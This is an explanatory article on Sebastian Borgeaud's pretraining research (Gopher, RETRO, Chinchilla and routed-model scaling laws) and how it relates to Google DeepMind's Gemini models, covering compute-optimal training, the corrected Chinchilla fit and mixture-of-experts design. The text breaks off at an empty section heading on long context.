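# Sebastian Borgeaud and the pretraining of Google DeepMind's Gemini models

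## Gopher, RETRO and Chinchilla: Borgeaud's research before Gemini, 2021 to 2022

Sebastian Borgeaud is a research engineer at Google DeepMind, which builds Google's Gemini models. These are large language models, programs that learn statistical patterns from very large amounts of text (and, for Gemini, images, audio and video) and can then answer questions, write prose and produce code. Borgeaud was a text co-lead on the first Gemini model and later a pretraining lead on Gemini 3. Before Gemini, he co-wrote three DeepMind papers on how to train large language models: Gopher and RETRO in December 2021, and Chinchilla in March 2022. He also contributed to a 2022 paper on scaling laws for routed models. *Inside Gemini 3*, TeamDay's write-up of a podcast interview with him, lists Gopher, Chinchilla and RETRO as his background for the Gemini 3 role.

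### What happens in pretraining

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Pretraining is the first and usually the largest stage of its training. The model works through a huge amount of text and, at each point, assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The text contains the token that actually comes next, so nobody has to label anything. Later stages, together called post-training, turn the pretrained model into a usable assistant.

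Researchers measure progress by the loss. At each position, they take the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next, then average over all positions. A probability of one half gives a loss of 0.69, and a probability of one in a hundred gives 4.6, so lower is better. The loss can never reach zero on real text, because nobody can predict every next word with certainty.

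A model's parameters (N for their number) are the adjustable numbers inside it. Training changes them a little after each batch of text, in whatever direction reduces the loss. Training compute (C) is the total number of arithmetic operations that this takes, counted in floating-point operations, or FLOP. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, gave an estimate that has since become common. Each token costs about two operations per parameter when the model makes its prediction, one multiplication and one addition, and about four more when the training program works out how to adjust the parameters. For D tokens that comes to

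C ≈ 6ND.

A laboratory usually knows its compute budget C, the number of chips and weeks available for training, in advance. It can use that budget to train a large model on little text or a smaller model on more.

### Gopher

In *Scaling Language Models*, Rae, Borgeaud and colleagues (2021) used their compute to make models larger. They trained six, from 44 million parameters to 280 billion, and named the largest Gopher. All six were transformers, the neural network design behind nearly all large language models, and each was trained on 300 billion tokens. Their context window, the number of tokens a model can take into account at once, was 2,048. The text came from MassiveText, a 10.5-terabyte English collection that the team had filtered for quality and cleared of duplicates. Nearly half of the training text was web pages from the team's own crawl, and 27% was books. The rest was news,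 code, Wikipedia and a second web collection. The 300 billion tokens amounted to 12.8% of MassiveText.

Much of the work was engineering. Gopher's parameters and the optimizer state used to update them took up 2.5 tebibytes of memory, while each core of the TPUs (Google's own machine-learning chips) had 16 gibibytes, so the team had to split the model across many chips. The paper lists Borgeaud among the contributors to this task, as well as to model design and training strategy, saving the state of runs, the shared code library, the dataset and its analysis, fine-tuning, and experiments with distillation, in which a smaller model learns to match a larger one's output probabilities.

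The team tested the models on 152 tasks, including school and university exam questions, reading comprehension, fact-checking, common sense and plain text prediction. Of the 124 tasks with published results from other language models, Gopher beat the best result on 100. On a set of high-school reading exams it scored 71.6%, compared with 47.9% for the previous best language model. On MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions from 57 academic subjects, it scored 60.0%. GPT-3, OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter model of 2020, scored 43.9%, and the estimate for human experts was 89.8%.

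To see how much of this came from size, Rae and colleagues compared Gopher with the best of their own models of up to 7.1 billion parameters. On 79 tasks the relative gain exceeded 25%, on 57 it was smaller, and on 16 there was none. Medicine, science, the humanities and general knowledge gained most. Mathematics, logic and common sense gained much less, and on abstract algebra and high-school mathematics Gopher did worse than a smaller model. In fact-checking, larger models got better at telling true claims from false ones, but not at telling false claims from those for which the evidence was insufficient. Rae and colleagues took this to mean that scale had given the models more facts but not a deeper understanding. Larger models also answered toxic prompts with more toxic text, though they were better at recognising toxicity when asked to classify it.

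All six models were trained on the same number of tokens, so the comparison showed how much a larger model helps, but not whether Gopher would have done better with fewer parameters and more text.

### RETRO

Borgeaud was first author of *Improving language models by retrieving from trillions of tokens* (2021), which introduced the Retrieval-Enhanced Transformer, or RETRO. Extra parameters add computation to each prediction and also give a model more room to memorise its training text. Borgeaud, Mensch and colleagues tried to separate these two effects by moving much of the memorising into a database that the model could retrieve from.

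To build the database, the team split the text into chunks of 64 tokens. BERT, an older and much smaller language model, converted each chunk into a list of numbers that represents its content and is used to find it. With each list, the database stores the chunk itself and the 64 tokens that followed it in the original document. It includes those tokens because the text that followed a similar passage often helps predict what comes next in the current one.

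RETRO divides its own input the same way, splitting 2,048 tokens into 32 chunks. For each chunk, BERT computes an address, and a search program finds the stored chunks with the nearest addresses (two during training). A small additional network, the encoder, processes the retrieved passages. The main network uses the encoder's output in every third layer, starting from the sixth, to predict the following chunk. It predicts the first chunk without retrieved passages, because there is no earlier chunk to search with. During training, the team excluded search results that came from the same document the model was reading, since these would have given away the answer. Because BERT stayed unchanged, the team could do all the look-ups once, in advance, and store the results with the training data.

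The database held 600 billion tokens during training and 1.75 trillion during evaluation, when a search took about 10 milliseconds. Earlier retrieval systems for language models used databases of at most a few billion tokens.

RETRO, with 7.5 billion parameters, did better on most test sets of the Pile, a public collection of varied text, than both Gopher, which has about 37 times as many parameters, and Jurassic-1, a 178-billion-parameter model from AI21 Labs. Retrieval did not help on mathematics problems or on chat logs about the Ubuntu operating system, probably because the database contained little useful text for them. Elsewhere, the authors estimated that it helped about as much as a tenfold increase in parameters would.

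These results concern text prediction, where a model that can search its training data has an advantage if that data contains the test text. Borgeaud and colleagues checked for this by keeping only test chunks that shared fewer than eight consecutive tokens with the closest training chunk. RETRO still predicted the text better than the same model without retrieval, although they attributed part of its very large gain on one Wikipedia benchmark to overlap. After fine-tuning for question answering, RETRO answered 45.5% of a standard set of questions correctly, more than the ordinary transformer's 30.4% but less than the best specialised system's 54.7%.

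### Chinchilla

Three months later, much of the same team returned to a question Gopher had left open: how to divide a compute budget between model size and training data. The accepted answer at the time came from Kaplan and colleagues, then mostly at OpenAI. They had trained models of up to 1.5 billion parameters and found that loss falls as a power law as models, data and compute grow. They concluded that, for a compute budget C, the best model size grows as C^0.73 and the best number of training tokens only as C^0.27. By this rule, a laboratory with ten times the compute should make its model about 5.5 times larger but train it on only 1.8 times as much text. They also concluded that large models should stop training well before they have learned all they can.

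Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, pointed out how closely practice had followed this advice. Models had tripled in size in two years while the amount of text hardly moved:

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| LaMDA | 137 billion | 168 billion | 1.2 |
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 |
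| Jurassic-1 | 178 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 |
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 1.1 |
| Megatron-Turing NLG | 530 billion | 270 billion | 0.5 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 |

Their earlier work on RETRO had given them one hint that this was wrong. Its database gave the model access to about ten times as much text in training, and the model's success suggested that performance depended more on data than people had thought.

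For the Chinchilla paper, Borgeaud and his colleagues trained more than 400 models, with 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. They used three methods to estimate how best to divide compute between model size and training data.

In one approach, the team trained each model size, from 70 million to 10 billion parameters, in four runs of different lengths. For each of 1,500 amounts of compute, they found the run with the lowest loss at that amount and noted its model size and token count. The best model size N and the best token count D both grew with compute C as C^0.50.

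Another method held compute fixed. The team chose nine compute budgets and, for each one, trained models of many sizes, using less text for the larger models. Plotted against model size, the final losses for one budget form a valley, because models that are too small lack capacity and models that are too large are trained on too little text. The team fitted a parabola to each valley to find the best model size for that budget. With this method, the best model size N grew as C^0.49 and the amount of training text D as C^0.51, where C is compute.

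The last was to fit a single formula to the final losses of all the runs:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss that would remain even for a perfect predictor, because text is never fully predictable. A/N^α is the added loss from using a model of finite size, and B/D^β is the added loss from training on a finite amount of text. The published values were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

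The best split between parameters and tokens follows from minimising the loss formula with C = 6ND held fixed. More parameters then mean fewer tokens, and the loss is lowest where a one per cent increase in either would reduce it by the same amount, that is, where αA/N^α = βB/D^β. The best N therefore grows as C^(β/(α+β)) and the best D as C^(α/(α+β)). If α and β are equal, both exponents are one half, and parameters and tokens should grow in equal proportion. The published values gave exponents of 0.46 for N and 0.54 for D, so tokens should grow slightly faster than parameters.

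All three estimates contradicted Kaplan and colleagues. They implied that model size and training data should grow in equal proportion, so a laboratory with four times the compute should double both. The first method matches a 1-billion-parameter model with 20.2 billion tokens and a 10-billion-parameter model with 205 billion, which is the source of the rule of thumb of about 20 training tokens per parameter (D ≈ 20N).

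The rule is easy to apply. Substituting D = 20N into C = 6ND gives C = 120N², so

N = √(C/120).

Gopher's training took about 5.76 × 10²³ FLOP. Dividing by 120 gives 4.8 × 10²¹, and the square root of that is 6.9 × 10¹⁰. The same budget should therefore have gone to a model of about 69 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens. (A slightly more accurate count of Gopher's compute, 6.3 × 10²³ FLOP, raises the size to 72 billion.)

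Hoffmann and colleagues built almost exactly that model and named it Chinchilla. It had 70 billion parameters, a quarter of Gopher's size, and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, more than four times as much text. On MMLU it scored 67.6% against Gopher's 60.0%. It did better in 51 of the 57 subjects, the same in two and worse in four, including college mathematics and formal logic. On BIG-bench, a large collection of reasoning and language tasks, it averaged 65.1% against Gopher's 54.4%. Because it was smaller, Chinchilla also needed far less compute to produce each answer.

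Some of Chinchilla's advantage over Gopher may have come from changes to the training method. Chinchilla used a newer version of the optimiser (the procedure that updates the parameters) and kept a more precise copy of its parameters during training, and a test on a 680-million-parameter model showed that these changes help by themselves. The paper also acknowledges that there were only two runs at full scale. But the gain on MMLU was large, and the 400 smaller runs had predicted its direction.

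Hoffmann and colleagues attributed much of the difference between their result and that of Kaplan and colleagues to the learning rate, which controls the size of the adjustments made to the parameters. Training programs usually lower it gradually over the planned length of a run. Kaplan and colleagues used one schedule for all their models and took readings partway through, when the rate was still high. Such readings make short training look worse than it is, and Hoffmann and colleagues thought this contributed to the conclusion that model size should grow faster than the amount of text. Porian, Wortsman and colleagues later reproduced the older law in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* and disagreed with that explanation. They traced the gap to three other causes: how one counts the computation in the model's last layer, how long the learning rate takes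 to rise at the start of a run, and optimiser settings that need to change with model size. Once they had corrected for these, their results agreed closely with Chinchilla's.

### The faulty fit

In the Chinchilla paper, the fitted formula gave an optimal size of only 40 billion parameters for Gopher's compute budget, well below the roughly 70 billion estimated using the other methods. Borgeaud and his co-authors attributed the difference to a slight curve in the data that a pure power law cannot capture.

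Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues at the research group Epoch AI found a simpler cause in *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024). They did not have the original data, so they recovered it from a figure in the Chinchilla paper, reading model size and compute from the position of each dot and the loss from its colour. They obtained 245 runs, set aside five outliers and fitted the same formula again. Their values were E = 1.82, A = 482, B = 2,085, α = 0.348 and β = 0.366, which matched the data much better than the published ones. The Chinchilla paper also gave an implausibly narrow range for the exponent for N, 0.454 to 0.455. They estimated that this precision would have required some 600,000 training runs.

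Rounding caused part of the poor match. The paper's source file gives β as 0.2849, but the printed text has 0.28, which inflates the data penalty by about 13% at 100 billion tokens. The rest came from a mistake in the fitting, which Borgeaud explained in a Twitter thread after the first version of the critique appeared. According to Besiroglu and colleagues, the team had averaged the error over all runs instead of adding it up. The fitting program stops when further steps bring too little improvement, and averaging over hundreds of runs made every improvement look tiny, so the program stopped before reaching the best values. The same thing happened when the team refitted the formula to resampled data to estimate the uncertainty, so the values barely moved from their starting points and the resulting intervals were far too narrow.

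The correction strengthened the paper's main claim. With the new values, N should grow as C^0.51, in line with the other two methods, and the best ratio is again about 20 tokens per parameter, not the roughly 70 that the faulty fit had implied. For Gopher's compute budget, the corrected formula gives roughly 72 billion parameters and 1.3 trillion tokens, close to Chinchilla's size and training data. It also indicates that Gopher was too large for its budget and trained on too little text. Gopher's penalty is about 0.05 for limited size and 0.13 for limited text, while Chinchilla's are both about 0.08, for a lower total.

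The error mostly affected other people's calculations. In a companion post, Besiroglu and colleagues listed studies that had relied on the published values, including several of Epoch's own and work on how to balance the cost of training a model against the cost of running it. They also warned against treating the ratio of 20 tokens per parameter as exact. For budgets of 10²⁶ FLOP and above, their own fit is compatible with ratios from 4 to 40.

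Later work has mostly refined the method. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) retested the paper's guidance and found it holds up. Czech and colleagues (2026), cited in *Ambiguous Fits* (2026), report systematic biases in the parabolas used in the fixed-compute method. *Skaling* (2026) modifies the loss formula. On one large set of training runs, this cut the error in predicting larger models from 1.48 to 0.47, though it barely improved the most distant predictions.

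The way laboratories use the rule has changed more. As *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses, 20 tokens per parameter only gives the lowest training loss for a fixed training budget. It does not account for the cost of running the model afterwards. When a model will serve many users, it can be worth training a smaller one on far more text than the rule prescribes. The loss is somewhat higher for the compute spent, but answers are cheaper to produce, and developers now make this tradeoff deliberately.

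## Gemini 1.0: a text co-lead and a Chinchilla-style training plan, 2023

Google announced Gemini 1.0 in December 2023, in three sizes. Ultra was the largest, Pro was cheaper and faster to run, and Nano was small enough for a phone. The Gemini Team's technical report, *Gemini* (2023), ends with a long list of contributors, which gives Sebastian Borgeaud and Rohan Anil the title "Co-Lead, Text". The first version of the list gives Yonghui Wu the same title, while a later version puts Wu among the technical leads of the Gemini app and mentions the text role in a footnote. Anil and Wu were listed first and last on the report for PaLM 2, Google's previous flagship language model, whereas Borgeaud came from the DeepMind group behind Gopher and Chinchilla.

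The Gemini Team defines a lead as someone responsible for a sub-team throughout the project. Core contributors, the next role down, had a significant impact throughout, and contributors took part for some of it. Contributions within each role count as equal and the names are in random order, so Borgeaud's place near the top of the list doesn't mean he contributed more than the other leads. The later version lists 34 Gemini leads, not counting those for the app. Above them, Jeff Dean and Oriol Vinyals set the project's overall technical direction, and Demis Hassabis and Koray Kavukcuoglu ran its organisation. Vinyals had also co-written the Gopher and Chinchilla papers.

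The later list names Slav Petrov as overall post-training lead but gives nobody the title of pretraining lead. Several teams shared the pretraining work, with separate leads for text, vision, audio, data, infrastructure and code. Katie Millican, who co-led data, and Tom Hennigan, who co-led infrastructure, were Borgeaud's co-authors on Chinchilla. TWIML AI's podcast page for *Rethinking Pre-Training for Agentic AI with Aakanksha Chowdhery* credits Chowdhery with leading pretraining efforts for PaLM and early Gemini models, although the Gemini list has Chowdhery as a core contributor. Borgeaud was therefore one of several people who led parts of Gemini 1.0's pretraining, and the record doesn't show that he led all of it.

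### Architecture and data

Like Gopher and Chinchilla, Gemini 1.0 models are decoder-only transformers, which generate each token based on the tokens before it. Gemini's context window is about 32,000 tokens, roughly 16 times Gopher's. To make such long inputs practical, the team used more efficient forms of attention, such as multi-query attention.

The bigger change was that the Gemini team trained its models on text, images, audio and video together from the start, whereas Gopher and Chinchilla were trained only on text. A user can mix these in one input. The model receives video as a series of frames, and audio as the output of a separate Google speech model, which preserves details that a transcript would lose. It can also produce images, as sequences of image tokens. The team based Gemini's handling of image input partly on Flamingo, a 2022 DeepMind model whose paper Borgeaud had co-written.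 Unlike Gemini, Flamingo added vision to an already trained language model.

Training on all kinds of data at once could have made the models worse at each kind. The team concluded that it had not, because Ultra achieved the best published result on 30 of 32 benchmarks, including 10 of 12 for text and reasoning. But these results compare Ultra with other models, so they cannot show how a text-only Gemini trained with the same compute would have done.

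The data came from web documents, books and code in many languages, along with images, audio and video. The team used hand-written rules and trained classifiers to filter out low-quality material, and also filtered out content that Google's policies treat as harmful. It deleted benchmark questions so that the models could not memorise the answers. It trained the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, on a large sample of the whole collection. This gave a better vocabulary and let the models handle non-Latin scripts efficiently, which can speed up training and use.

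The team trained smaller models on different data mixtures to decide how much of each kind of data to include. It also changed the mixture during training, giving more weight to what it calls domain-relevant data towards the end. It did not specify the domains or the size of the change. Rae and colleagues had published the share of each source in Gopher's training text, but the Gemini report has no such breakdown.

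The team found that a little extra training data could distort a benchmark score. HellaSwag tests whether a model can pick the most sensible ending for a short passage. The team trained Ultra for another hundred steps on web extracts that matched HellaSwag's training set, which it had not used in Gemini's pretraining. Ultra's score rose to 96.0%, above the 92.3% the team measured for GPT-4. The team then decided to publish only HellaSwag results with this kind of contamination removed.

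### How many tokens to train on

For the largest Gemini models, the team chose the number of training tokens by following the approach of Hoffmann and colleagues, known as the Chinchilla paper. This is the clearest link to Borgeaud's earlier research, as he is one of four authors listed as equal contributors to that paper. The Gemini report does not record who made the decision, so it is not evidence that Borgeaud chose the approach himself.

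A team can also follow the approach without using 20 tokens per parameter, since repeating the fitting with its own data and architecture may give a different ratio. *Agentic Large Language Models* likewise treats 20 as an empirical calibration rather than something that follows cleanly from the fitted formula.

The team trained the smaller Gemini models on significantly more tokens than this approach would give, in order to get better performance for a given cost of use. It cites Meta's first LLaMA models as a precedent. A short calculation shows how much this can save. Running the finished model takes about 2 operations per parameter for each token, a third of the cost in training. If a model with N parameters trains on D tokens and then processes T tokens for its users, the total is

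C_total ≈ 6ND + 2NT.

The Chinchilla rule considers only the first term. The second depends on the model's size but not on how long it trained.

Chinchilla itself can serve as an example. According to the corrected loss formula of Besiroglu and colleagues, a model half its size would reach the same loss after about 3.65 trillion training tokens, or 104 per parameter. If users then put 10 trillion tokens through either model, the costs in FLOP are:

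| | 70 billion parameters, 1.4 trillion tokens | 35 billion parameters, 3.65 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 5.9 × 10²³ | 7.7 × 10²³ |
| Use | 14.0 × 10²³ | 7.0 × 10²³ |
| Total | 19.9 × 10²³ | 14.7 × 10²³ |

The smaller model costs 30% more to train but 26% less overall. It becomes cheaper once users have run about 2.6 trillion tokens through it.

The same reasoning gives a general condition. For a chosen loss, total compute is lowest when

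αA/N^α = (1 + T/3D) × βB/D^β.

If the model is never used (T = 0), this is the Chinchilla condition. If it processes three times as many tokens in use as in training, the left side should be twice βB/D^β. The developer should then accept a larger penalty for limited size and compensate with more training text.

Sardana, Portes and colleagues (2024) analyzed this problem in *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal*. For 10 trillion tokens of expected use, they recommended replacing a 30-billion-parameter Chinchilla-style model with an equally good 13.6-billion-parameter one trained on 2.84 times as much text, which would cut total compute by 28%. They found that the ordinary Chinchilla choice is close to the best when use is much smaller than the amount of training text. Their percentages are based on the Chinchilla paper's original coefficients, so they are affected by the error in that fit. A developer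 also has to guess the demand for a model before training it.

They then tested whether small models keep improving with longer training. They trained 47 models with 150 million to 6 billion parameters on 10 to 10,000 tokens per parameter, though only the smallest reached the upper end. The loss kept falling, but more slowly than a formula fitted to runs of ordinary length would predict, so calculations like the one above probably make very long training look somewhat too good. Developers have trained models that long anyway. Meta trained its Llama 3 models on 15 trillion tokens, or nearly 1,900 per parameter for the 8-billion-parameter version.

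The case for small models becomes stronger if a model makes many attempts at each question, as Ultra did on the MMLU exam questions. Ultra wrote out 32 solutions to each question and used the most common answer if enough of them agreed. Otherwise, it used a single direct answer. This method gave Ultra its headline score of 90.0%, just above the estimate for human experts. With only one direct answer per question, it scored 84.0%, slightly below GPT-4's 84.2%.

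Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, added repeated attempts to the scaling law. With k attempts, a model with N parameters uses about 2Nk operations per token, so a model half the size can make twice as many attempts with the same compute. They fitted their formulas to 106 models and tested them on eight tasks. The best choice shifted to much smaller models trained on far more than 20 tokens per parameter, and these models kept their advantage after fine-tuning. All the models had fewer than a billion parameters, and a question counted as solved if any attempt was correct, although in practice someone still has to identify the correct attempt.

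Google has not published how far past the Chinchilla amount it trained the smaller Gemini models. Reiner Pope, a former Google engineer, made a rough guess for current models generally in a 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He assumed that developers spend similar amounts on pretraining, reinforcement learning and use. A model that handles 50 million tokens a second for two months processes some 200 trillion tokens, so pretraining should use a similar number. For a model that uses 100 billion parameters per token, the Chinchilla rule would give only 2 trillion. Every step in Pope's estimate of about 100 times the Chinchilla amount is a guess, but a large error in any one of them would still leave the estimate well above the rule.

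### Training across several data centres

Google trained Gemini 1.0 on its own TPUv4 and TPUv5e chips. The TPUv4 chips used for Ultra come in pods of 4,096. An optical switch can rearrange the connections between blocks of 64 chips in a pod in about ten seconds. The team kept a few blocks in each pod free to replace faulty ones and to allow for maintenance.

Training Ultra required several pods in more than one data centre. The team divided the model across the chips within each pod and gave each pod a different portion of every batch of data. The pods trained synchronously, exchanging updates over Google's network, and a single program directed the whole run.

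With so many chips, some are always failing. Training systems usually save the model's state to storage at intervals. After a failure, the whole system reloads the last saved state and repeats the work done since. At Ultra's scale this would have wasted too much time, so the team kept several copies of the state in the chips' memory and recovered directly from an intact one. For the largest training job, the share of time spent on useful new steps, which the team calls goodput, rose from 85% to 97%.

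Silent data corruption occurs when a chip returns a wrong result without reporting an error. This is extremely rare on any one chip, but the team expected it to affect Gemini's training every week or two. The team had made the whole system deterministic, so repeating a step with the same inputs should give exactly the same result. Engineers could replay a suspicious step and trace a mismatch to the faulty hardware. They also ran checks on idle machines to catch bad chips before using them.

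Borgeaud had worked on splitting Gopher across chips, but Gemini's infrastructure had four separate co-leads. Nothing in the Gemini report links him to these methods.

### What Google withheld

The Gopher and Chinchilla papers gave each model's size, number of training tokens and compute. Google published much less about Gemini. Ultra's model card, a standard summary at the end of the Gemini report, lists both compute requirements and model statistics as "Not reported". The report also leaves out the number of training tokens and the number of chips. It gives sizes only for the two versions of Nano, which have 1.8 billion and 3.25 billion parameters and which the team trained by distillation from larger Gemini models. For Pro, it adds only that pretraining took weeks and used a fraction of Ultra's resources.

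Epoch AI estimates Ultra's training compute at 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about 87 times Gopher's, and labels the figure low-precision. Epoch combined what is known about the hardware with an estimate from benchmark scores. To make the benchmark estimate, it fitted a curve relating scores to compute for models whose compute is known, then used the curve to infer Ultra's compute from its scores. When Epoch tested this benchmark method on models with known compute, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average.

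Purely as an illustration, the 20-to-1 rule turns Epoch's figure into a model size:

N = √(5 × 10²⁵ / 120) ≈ 6.5 × 10¹¹.

That is about 645 billion parameters and 12.9 trillion training tokens. If Epoch's figure is off by a factor of 2.2 in either direction, the model could have from about 435 billion to 960 billion parameters. The ratio of tokens to parameters is also uncertain. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) cites later work that puts it closer to 25, which would give about 577 billion parameters and 14.4 trillion tokens.

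Gemini's mixture of data is another reason to doubt the rule, which comes from models trained only on text. *Scaling Laws for Native Multimodal Models* (2025) reports that, for models trained on several kinds of data from the start, the best size grows with compute C as C^0.526 and the best number of tokens as C^0.473. This favours more parameters and fewer tokens than for text-only models. Over an 87-fold increase in compute, those exponents would lower a ratio of 20 tokens per parameter to about 16, if nothing else changed. Models that process images and text in one network from the first layer do best with fewer parameters and more tokens than models with a separate image encoder. The researchers checked their predictions only on models of up to 8 billion parameters, far smaller than any plausible size for Ultra.

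## Gemini 1.5 to 2.5: mixture-of-experts and long context, 2024 to 2025

Google announced Gemini 1.5 in February 2024, two months after Gemini 1.0. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, and Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, wrote in *Our next-generation model* that the mid-sized version, 1.5 Pro, performed about as well as 1.0 Ultra while using less compute. Gemini 1.5 had a mixture-of-experts (MoE) design, in which each token passes through only a small part of the network. It could also take in up to 1 million tokens at once, about 30 times as many as Gemini 1.0. Gemini 2.5 followed in 2025 with both features.

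### How a mixture-of-experts model works

A transformer layer has two main parts. Attention lets each token draw on information from other tokens, and a feed-forward network then processes each token separately. The feed-forward networks hold most of the model's parameters. In an ordinary, or dense, model, every token uses all of these parameters. A mixture-of-experts (MoE) layer instead has many feed-forward networks, called experts, and sends each token to only a few of them.

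A small network called the router chooses the experts. A token reaches the layer as a list of numbers, x. The router multiplies x by a table of learned weights, which gives one score per expert, and converts the scores into probabilities g that add up to one. It then picks the K experts with the highest probabilities. Each chosen expert processes the token, and the layer adds up their outputs f, weighted by the probabilities:

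output = Σ gᵢ(x) fᵢ(x), summed over the K chosen experts.

The weighting also lets developers train the router. Picking the top K experts is an all-or-nothing choice, so training cannot use it to work out how a small change in the router would affect the loss. The probabilities change smoothly, so training can raise the probability of an expert whose output helped. Most developers also penalise uneven use, because otherwise the router may send most tokens to a few experts and leave the others idle.

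Google has not published the number or size of Gemini's experts, but the developers of some open models publish such figures. The model card in Dell's *Qwen3.5 397B A17B* describes a model from the Chinese company Alibaba that has 397 billion parameters and uses 17 billion of them, or 4.3%, for each token. In each of the model's 60 layers, a router picks ten of 512 experts for each token, and one additional expert processes every token.

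Each expert has about 12.6 million parameters, so the experts in all 60 layers hold about 387 billion, nearly all of the model's parameters. A token passes through 11 experts per layer and uses 8.3 billion of these parameters. The rest of the 17 billion active parameters are in parts that every token uses, such as attention. At about 2 operations per active parameter, processing one token takes 34 billion operations. A dense model of the same total size would need 794 billion, or 23 times as many.

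This design saves computation but not memory. Any token may need any expert, so the system has to keep all of them loaded. Google engineers who adapted Qwen3.5 to the company's chips in 2026 had to load about 400 gigabytes of parameters, more than two of its Ironwood TPUs can hold. They split each layer's experts among eight devices, 64 on each, so they had to move data between devices at every layer.

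Several small experts can also be more useful than one large one. *The power of fine-grained experts* (2025) gives an example with three topics and three languages. A model that sends each token to one expert needs nine experts to cover every combination, while a model that sends each token to two needs only six, one for each topic and one for each language. In Qwen3.5, choosing 10 experts out of 512 allows about 3 × 10²⁰ combinations in every layer.

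### Borgeaud's earlier paper on routing

Borgeaud had co-written a paper on mixture-of-experts (MoE) models, *Unified Scaling Laws for Routed Language Models* (Clark, de las Casas et al., 2022), in February 2022, a month before Chinchilla. He was tenth of its 26 authors, and the first four shared first authorship. The team trained 168 models of six sizes, some dense and the others with 2 to 512 experts and up to 200 billion parameters in total. In the main experiments, every other layer was an MoE layer that sent each token to a single expert.

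The team compared three ways of choosing that expert. A learned router with a step that spread tokens evenly over the experts worked best, followed by a router trained by reinforcement learning. A fixed rule that assigned each vocabulary entry to an expert came last.

Routing lowered the loss at every size the team tried, but it helped larger models less. They described this with a formula for the loss L:

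log L = a log N + b log E + c log N log E + d

N is the number of parameters that one token uses, and E is the number of experts, adjusted for very small and very large numbers. For the best router, a = −0.082, b = −0.108 and c = 0.009. Because b is negative, adding experts reduces the loss. The positive c weakens this effect as N grows, and the effect disappears when log N = −b/c. That happens at 937 billion parameters per token for the best router, and at about 85 billion and 83 billion for the other two methods.

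The formula also gives the size of the dense model that would match a routed one. With 64 experts, a model that uses 1 billion parameters per token is about as good as a dense model with 3 billion, but one that uses 100 billion is only about as good as a dense model with 145 billion. Clark and colleagues recommended routing with 64 or 128 experts for any model that uses up to 1.3 billion parameters per token.

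### How later work revised the result

Clark and colleagues trained every model on 130 billion tokens. They warned that the cut-offs depended heavily on this number and should rise with more training. Their predicted cut-off of 937 billion parameters therefore applied to a model trained on only 0.14 tokens per parameter, far below the Chinchilla rule of about 20.

Krajewski, Ludziejewski and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Fine-Grained Mixture of Experts*, also varied the amount of training text. They ran more than 100 experiments on models with 129 million to 3.7 billion parameters, using 16 to 130 billion tokens. When each model had the best number of tokens for its compute budget, MoE models beat dense ones at every budget, and their advantage grew with scale. They estimated that an MoE model trained with 10²⁰ FLOP matches a dense model trained with 20 times as much compute. Above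 10²⁵ FLOP, they estimated an advantage of more than 40 times, although that is a long extrapolation from models this small.

Their results also explain the earlier finding. MoE models need longer training before they outperform dense models. If the number of tokens stays fixed as models grow, all the models eventually become so undertrained that the dense ones perform better.

Krajewski and colleagues also tested the size of the experts. Developers had usually made each expert as large as the feed-forward network it replaced, but the team found that smaller experts were better at almost any compute budget. The router has to score every expert, so dividing them too finely slows routing. In one small model, splitting each standard expert into eight gave the best result for a given training time, while splitting it into 16 made routing too slow.

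The same group then put the number of experts and the number of tokens into one formula. Ludziejewski, Pióro and colleagues (2025), in *Joint MoE Scaling Laws*, fitted it to more than 280 models with up to 2.7 billion active parameters. Their formula keeps Clark and colleagues' observation that the benefit of experts shrinks with model size when the number of tokens is fixed. It adds that the benefit grows with more training text. For a budget of 10²² FLOP, it recommends:

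| Experts | Active parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per active parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (dense) | 18.8 billion | 88.6 billion | 4.7 |
| 8 | 14.4 billion | 115.8 billion | 8.0 |
| 32 | 12.2 billion | 136.9 billion | 11.2 |

A model with more experts should therefore have fewer active parameters and train on more text. The dense model's ratio of tokens to parameters is well below Chinchilla's 20, which is further evidence that such ratios do not transfer reliably between training setups.

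Ludziejewski and colleagues also found that MoE models can make better use of memory than dense ones. They compared a dense model of 1.1 billion parameters with MoE models of the same total size and training compute. The MoE models used fewer parameters per token, so they could be trained on more text with the same compute, and they reached a lower loss. This does not hold for every budget. According to the formula, a dense model is still better for 10²⁴ FLOP of training compute and a single chip with 80 gigabytes of memory. With eight such chips, the best choice is an MoE model with 16 experts.

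*Towards a Comprehensive Scaling Law of Mixture-of-Experts* (2025) combines still more variables. It compares six formulas, and only the one by Clark and colleagues has no term for the amount of training text.

### What Gemini 2.5 took from these papers

Google's *Gemini 2.5* (2025), the technical report on the 2.0 and 2.5 models, cites Clark and colleagues as one of eight references for the MoE design. This connects Borgeaud's earlier research to Gemini's architecture only loosely, because the citation supports a general description of MoE models, which doesn't show that the Gemini team used the 2022 formula to choose its experts. In the 1.5 announcement, Pichai and Hassabis had named other Google research on MoE, including GShard and the Switch Transformer, but not the Clark paper.

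The Gemini 1.0 team cited the Chinchilla paper when describing how it chose token counts. The 2.5 report does not cite the paper, and Google's description of 2.5 pretraining does not explain how the team chose token counts. The team may still have used the Chinchilla approach, refitted for an MoE model.

### Long context

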